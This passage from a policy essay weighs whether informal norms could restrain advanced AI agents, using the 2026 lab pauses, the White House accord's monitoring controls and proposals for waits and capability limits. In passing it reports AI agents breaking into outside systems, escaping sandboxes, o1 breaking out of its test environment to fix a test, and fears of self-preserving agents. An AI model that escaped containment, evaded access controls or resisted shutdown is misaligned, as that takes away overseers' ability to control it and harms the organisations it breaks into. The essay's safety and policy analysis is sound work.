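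Nobody set a number or a date for the slower pace they had endorsed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Both leading companies were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it worked on safety.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises:

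- Controls during training and deployment would monitor whether models were trying to enter systems they should not.
- An internal team would verify that those controls worked.
- An outside auditor would check them independently.
- A committee of independent directors would review the audits and make the company fix any problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies and the government set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how capable models may be or how fast companies may develop them. They could still help a later agreement to stop development,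 since an auditor already inside a company would be well placed to confirm that it had stopped.

### Two proposals and no joint limit

On 30 November the two companies described a possible common limit. Amodei wanted Congress to require developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He wanted to prevent AI systems from building ever better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait, though techtrenches.dev notes that safety and security research is exempt and that the company decides what qualifies.

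Lifland considers this idea more promising than delaying pretraining. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. He assumes in both cases that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Companies would have to use the same test text and scoring method for their figures to be comparable.

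Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and at the first threshold the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

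OpenAI had a practical reason to want common rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI published its own perplexity scores as a first step, although it considered them commercially sensitive. This was a small concession, because rivals could learn from the scores without revealing their own.

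Hassabis also endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. By early December none of these proposals had become an agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could more easily afford to comply than small ones.

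Competition law may also make it harder for AI companies to agree on limits. Biologists could agree to postpone an experiment without worrying that a court would treat them as a cartel, but AI companies that agree to develop products more slowly cannot be so sure. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that their public statements about pacing the frontier amount to an illegal agreement. Current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that existing guidance on sharing information about cyber threats does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. A statute like the one Amodei wants would largely avoid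 the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

### Two ways to read 2026

The events of 2026 can be read as proof that restraint is possible. Companies in an expensive race stopped training their best models, shelved a release and moved engineers to safety work, though no law required it. Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can slow down without waiting for another accident. These were larger sacrifices than signing the 2017 principles or withholding GPT-2.

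The less flattering reading, that the restraint was brief, unilateral and prompted by accidents, fits most of the record better. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks and 11 days, though the largest run was on hold longer. Each company decided for itself when to start and stop. Four of the five cases followed a break-in, an escape or a failed internal test. By Anthropic's own account, its November delay is the exception, though it also came after a summer of accidents.

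Self-interest also explains much of what the companies did. A developer risks lawsuits and investigations if its agents break into other organisations, and it loses a very valuable asset if thieves steal its model weights. It would have reason to fix such problems even if it didn't care what its peers expected. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that developers can stop training than that a shared norm made them stop. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if rival companies promised each other to wait and kept that promise even when they had profitable models that seemed safe.

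## Do advanced AI agents meet those conditions?

Rival AI companies have to agree on what they are giving up before they can promise each other to hold back. The biologists of 1974 named two types of experiment. People who want to restrain AI agents have proposed several limits, and one may allow a system that another forbids.

### Where the line could go

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. Higher up, the model decides which part of the program runs next, which software tools to use and whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that developers should not build systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems might override human control.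 They accept agents over which people keep some control.

This line is hard to apply in practice. Coding agents write and run code all the time, so whether they exceed their constraints depends largely on how well their sandbox works. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI had meant to confine reached the internet. A company could therefore break this norm through a configuration error, much as Ian Kennedy said he had cloned the wrong virus by accident in 1980.

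*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) objects to agency itself in very capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A researcher might ask how likely a compound is to cure an infection, then decide whether to run a trial. Bengio and colleagues would prefer to avoid highly capable general agents, but if people build them anyway, the same system could serve as a check by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high.

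Even a system that only answers questions can affect events, since an election forecast may change how people vote. One proposed remedy is to have the system base every prediction on a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That might work, but anyone checking compliance would have to examine how a company trained its model and what it asks the model to do.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions, which may be general and capable but is passive. Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm it causes even if nobody could prove they were careless. He also wants legal caps on computing, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic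 operations to train a model and 10²⁰ a second to run it. Numerical caps are unusually clear, though he acknowledges that computing is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Narrower proposals forbid particular acts. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Dario Amodei's proposal is narrower still, because it only has companies wait a fixed time before using a new model to improve its successors.

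| What the norm would forbid | Would it stop an ordinary coding agent in a sandbox? | What an outsider would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running self-written code beyond set constraints | No, if the sandbox holds | The security of the sandbox |
| Agency in highly capable systems | Probably, if the model is capable and general enough | How the company trains and uses the model |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Only if the agent is strong in all three | Three properties that people measure differently, or the amount of computing |
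| Particular acts, such as self-copying | No | Whether the system could perform the act |
| Early use of a new model to improve its successors | No, unless it does that work | Dates and records of internal use |

Companies have not agreed on any of these lines, so advanced AI agents do not meet the condition of a clear line. A ban on self-copying would probably be the easiest to agree on, because few customers want a system that copies itself without permission. Developers would give up more by accepting limits on self-improvement, since automating their own research could put them ahead of rivals.

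### From autocomplete to agent

Researchers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines from a distance, and compares it to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. For AI agents it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. They name each level after the user's role. Applied to a coding assistant, the levels look like this:

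| Level | User's role | How the coding assistant works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests the next lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects them |
| 2 | Collaborator | It shares a plan with the programmer, and the two work on separate tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | It plans and writes the program, asking the programmer for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | It works alone until it needs a password or permission for a consequential step |
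| 5 | Observer | It makes every decision, and the programmer can only watch or switch it off |

The assistant stops being a pure tool at level 2, because it can do some tasks while the programmer works on others. By level 4 it is an agent under almost any definition. Feng, McDonald and Zhang place OpenAI's Operator, a product that uses a computer much as a person does, at level 2.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision that is separate from capability. The same model, with the same tools on the same computer, could run at any of their five levels of autonomy. This separation helps a norm because a company could sell its most capable model as a level 1 assistant. But it also makes the norm easy to evade. Someone else could raise the level by rewriting the software around the model, and a user who approves every request without reading it has something close to a level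 5 agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang similarly argue that an agent that can earn money by itself once a person clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

People also disagree about whether anyone has reached the top level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of many such scales, reports, citing a 2025 source, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But on the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, a model that writes and runs new code is already at the highest level. A developer who read both could not tell whether fully autonomous agents were already on sale.

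### Why developers remove the human step

The technical difference between a tool and an agent can be small, as in Holden Karnofsky's original idea of tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could choose to build the tool, but they can just as easily choose to build the agent.

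Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push companies to turn AI tools into agents. People who use a navigation program want to reach their destination, and the directions are only a means to that. As the software improves, the person who checks or acts on its output also becomes a bottleneck. Suppose an AI system spends 30 minutes on a programming task and a programmer spends another 30 checking the work. If the system becomes ten times faster, the task still takes 33 minutes. If the company also drops the checks, it takes three minutes.

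The checks may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Branwen writes that after about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Second, he argues that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and look things up should learn more efficiently than one given a fixed set of examples. An agent can also decline to act when acting would not help, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

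The economic argument is persuasive where speed is valuable and mistakes are easy to correct, as in much programming. It is weaker where the harm from one error outweighs the time saved, and Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The argument about intelligence is less decisive. Large models learn a great deal from predicting existing text, which requires no action in the world, so a tool can have much of an agent's knowledge. A company with a good tool therefore needs relatively little further work to build an agent.

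Training may push in the same direction without anyone choosing it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests weakening a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make the product less useful to many customers, so a company would need a reason to expect its rivals to do the same.

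### Few developers, and even fewer chip makers

AI development partly meets the condition of having few practitioners. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their employees know one another well enough to have signed a joint statement on pacing. In these respects they resemble the biologists of 1974, but unlike those biologists, they would have to win over companies and governments in China.

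Far more people can build an agent than can train a frontier model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can build an agent by connecting the model to software tools. These models generally trail the best private ones, but the lag only delays wide access to a given capability, as it did when two students matched GPT-2.

Better methods also reduce the computing that a given capability requires. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He doesn't know whether this holds for the most capable systems. If it did, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in five years. A norm against building systems with a given capability would have to bind more people every year.

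Gatekeepers could be stronger here than in any of the biological cases. According to Aguirre, ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Suppliers could also help enforce a limit by building chips that confirm their location, connect only with approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computing unless someone renews the licence.

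These gatekeepers have much less reason to refuse than the NIH did, because the NIH lost nothing by withholding a grant. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells to a developer, and Google trains frontier models itself. Microsoft and Amazon could refuse computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have close partnerships with them and gain from their success. Private investors also hope to profit from more capable systems. No chip maker or cloud company is known to have turned a developer away for making its agents too autonomous.

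Controlling chips would also work better against training than against the later step of turning a model into an agent, which needs little computing. The condition that gatekeepers exist is therefore only partly met. The suppliers could stop a large project, but so far nobody has given them a reason to do so.

### What an agent is worth

The most important condition in the earlier cases was that the gain was small or could be postponed, and this is the condition AI agents most clearly fail. Aguirre says companies could capture a large share of the world's annual economic output of about $100 trillion by replacing human labour. He also cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined artificial general intelligence as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. These sums are still ambitions, but agents already have paying customers. Mitchell and colleagues found that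 by early 2025 companies were selling agents to arrange meetings, write social media posts and handle customer support.

The calculation that deterred the academic from a $200,000 gain gives a very different result for an AI developer. Suppose breaking a norm were worth $10 billion to the developer, a tenth of the figure in the leaked documents, and the chance of being caught were 60%. Leaving conscience aside, the loss from being caught would have to exceed about $16.7 billion to deter the developer. Colleagues' disapproval could cost that much only if it drove away customers, staff or investors.

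None of the twelve earlier cases involved a potential gain this large. The gene-cloning companies of the 1980s could follow the NIH guidelines and still sell insulin, but a company that gave up agents altogether would give up the product itself. The earlier cases therefore don't show whether informal restraint would hold against so large a gain.

Developers could more easily postpone the gain from advanced agents than give it up. If every leading developer waited 60 days before using a new model for its own research, each would keep roughly the same competitive position and most of the eventual income. A company that waited alone could lose much of its lead. The condition is not met for a lasting limit on agents, but it could be partly met for a short delay that rivals also observe.

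### What outsiders can see and punish

People outside a company can see which agents it sells and can test how much those agents do without permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of the required score, a person gives it more help each round, starting with simple approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it succeeds. The least help it needs indicates its level of autonomy. An independent body could then issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent, its tools or its setting.

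Certificates would make breaches by honest companies easier to notice, but they would do little about agents used only inside the company that built them. A developer can run a new model at level 4 or 5 on its own research for months before release without customers knowing. OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, and outsiders learned of it only when the company announced it weeks later. The visibility condition is therefore partly met for products and hardly met for internal use.

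Peers can do little to punish a breach beyond criticising the company in public, resigning from it or refusing to join it. These penalties might matter a great deal to a company that depends on a few hundred researchers, but no developer is known to have suffered them for building overly autonomous agents. A breach by one company could even lead another to loosen its own limits, as OpenAI's framework allows.

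Rivals who jointly refused to do business with an offender might also be breaking competition law. In the lawsuit over pacing the frontier, users are already trying to punish companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The condition that peers can impose effective penalties is not met.

### How a pause could end, and what law stands behind it

Short pauses at single companies have had clear end points, such as the repair of a sandbox. A lasting limit on autonomy would need a better way to decide when developers could proceed. Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other dangerous industries publish similar figures. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down.

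Such proofs exist for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls extending them to whole AI systems "very ambitious". The biologists at Asilomar could expect weakened bacteria soon, whereas nobody can say when an equivalent for AI agents will arrive. The restriction could also delay research into how agents fail, because researchers need agents to study. Early rules on recombinant DNA similarly limited the experiments that would have measured the danger. Testing agents in sealed environments would help, provided the environments were more secure than those of 2026.

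This condition is partly met. Several proposals describe what should end a restraint, but no body exists to decide whether it should end. OpenAI's leaders, for example, suggested loosening limits as safety methods improve, but did not say who would decide.

Existing law punishes some of the harm that agents do, including break-ins, which gives developers a reason to be careful. It does not forbid building highly autonomous systems. Aguirre points out that the European Union's AI Act does not treat artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military systems, and restricts what companies offer in Europe but not what they develop elsewhere. The Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but a later administration rescinded it.

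The threat of legislation is also a weaker restraint than it was in 1977, when biologists followed the NIH guidelines partly to avoid a worse law from Congress. In 2026 some of the leading companies were asking Congress for rules, which the president opposed. The White House accord adds auditors and deadlines but no formal enforcement. The condition of a legal backstop is therefore partly met, and the backstop is weakest against a company that builds something dangerous without harming anyone in the process.

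### How much harm could one breach do?

A programmer who lets a coding agent work without approval may lose some files. At the other extreme, Bengio and colleagues fear that an agent could preserve itself, gain resources and become impossible to stop. They do not claim to know how likely this is, but they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%. They argue that the precautionary principle applies when a risk is very severe and its probability is unknown.

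How reliably developers must follow a norm depends on how likely a breach is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose society would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and each developer acts independently and breaches the norm at most once a year. The table shows the highest yearly chance of a breach per developer that would keep the total risk within that limit.

| Share of breaches that end in catastrophe | 10 developers | 200 developers |
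|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Any rate | 5% |

If every breach would be catastrophic, no norm in the earlier cases has come close to proving reliable enough, because the records are too short to demonstrate such a low failure rate. If only one breach in a hundred would be catastrophic, a norm could be reliable enough even if ten developers between them broke it about once in a decade. Much of the argument over whether norms are good enough for AI is therefore about what share of breaches would be catastrophic, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

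Agents add a complication that biologists did not face, because a developer could sincerely try to follow the norm and still breach it. A scientist who forbade an experiment in her own laboratory could be fairly sure that it wouldn't happen, but a company may forbid its agents to break into other computers and find that some do it anyway. The chance of a breach rises with the number of times the agents run. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule, and the runs fail independently, a million runs give a 63% chance of at least one breach.

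The break-ins of 2026 show that this kind of failure happens at leading companies. The break-ins caused limited harm, and the companies stopped the agents. They are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave, but they are a good reason to prefer limits that a company can enforce on itself, such as not running a model until its sandbox has passed an outside test.

### Feasible, futile or unnecessary

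*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is common, and that valuable technologies are often delayed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Other technologies are delayed for no strong reason. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people assume, and that those who worry about AI tend to treat any incentive to build it as irresistible.

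Coordination need not involve a world government. Katja Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone would gain from it. If developers came to believe that a certain kind of AI would probably destroy them too, they would have no more reason to build it than people have to eat sand.

Her argument works best for a system that everyone recognises as fatal. The agents on sale in 2026 are useful, and developers disagree about when a more capable one would become dangerous. In many of her examples, including the strep vaccines, restraint also depended on regulators, so they are better evidence that societies can restrain a technology than that norms alone can do it.

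Matthijs Maas is more guarded in his Verfassungsblog essay. He counts more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. He also notes that in the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. But he finds that several conditions that helped in the past, such as a single institution controlling the whole technology or the public finding it repugnant, are missing or weaker for AI. He regards restraint as a backup strategy worth preparing, but doesn't predict that it will work.

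People who think competition will defeat restraint expect the most careful developers to stop first. Grace attributes a version of this objection to the writer Scott Alexander, who warned that safety campaigns would mainly slow American progress and the friendliest companies, leaving more reckless ones to win. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. Branwen's argument implies that a tool-only company would fall behind in both sales and the intelligence of its systems even if none of its rivals were reckless.

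The pauses of 2026 count against the most extreme version of this view, that competitive pressure allows no delay at all. Companies with strong incentives to continue stopped some of their work and did not lose the race in a few weeks. But they stopped only briefly and never agreed to do without agents, so the record suggests only that short delays are possible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a special restraint on AI is unnecessary. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Businesses would have reasons to use these, since an uncontrollable system is a poor product. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose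 attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such attempts are hard to enforce and concentrate power. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

Some of what happened in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Developers repaired their sandboxes and expanded monitoring for business reasons, without needing a norm against agents. But agents got past the access restrictions meant to contain them, at companies with more expertise than most of their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the damage was modest and the controls are improving. If the worst accidents will always be this modest, they are right that ordinary safety rules and liability should be enough. Their case is much weaker if one accident could be irreversible, because resilience depends on having time to recover.

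### What could be supplied without a central ban

| Condition | Late 2026 | What could improve it without a central ban |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Unmet | An agreement among leading developers on one narrow practice |
| Few practitioners | Partly met | Better protection of model weights, for a time |
| Gatekeepers | Partly met | Conditions on the sale of chips and cloud computing |
| Low or postponable gain | Unmet | Short waits that rivals share; strict liability |
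| Visible breaches | Partly met | Resident evaluators and records from the chips themselves |
| Penalties | Unmet | Contracts that let suppliers cut off an offender |
| Way out | Partly met | An independent body to judge the evidence |
| Legal backstop | Partly met | Laws on liability, disclosure and whistleblowing |

A clear line would be the easiest condition to meet. Leading developers could agree not to let a new model work on its successor until an outside evaluator has tested the new model's sandbox, and they would not need to define "agent" to do so. The evaluators could also report violations, and a standing panel could decide when the rule was no longer needed. Companies would need some assurance that competition law allowed the agreement, which officials could give without banning any development.

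Penalties are harder to impose, but possible. A cloud company could write the rule into its contracts and suspend customers who broke it, much as the NIH attached its guidelines to grants. Since the largest suppliers gain from their customers' success, they would probably do this only under pressure from governments, insurers or their own shareholders. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would create some of that pressure. It requires legislation, but developers could still build any system if they were willing to pay for the harm it caused. Liability would not deter a company that expected to go bankrupt before it could pay for a disaster, or a government that could not be sued in its own courts.

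No voluntary arrangement can make agents unprofitable. If the human step becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the work, companies that keep it will work more slowly and spend more than those that drop it, and the gap will widen as models improve. Even so, developers might agree to wait two or three months together. A lasting promise to sell only tools would need either a law strong enough to make agents less profitable or evidence of danger so convincing that companies no longer wanted to build them.

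A norm also can't limit how many people are able to build agents in the long run. Protecting weights and controlling chips can keep the newest capabilities in a few hands for a while, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government that wants autonomous weapons or an advantage over a rival may ignore the companies' agreement. Aguirre observes that armies have chosen not to produce cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though he thinks doing so is probably possible. He finds that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have been much less successful.
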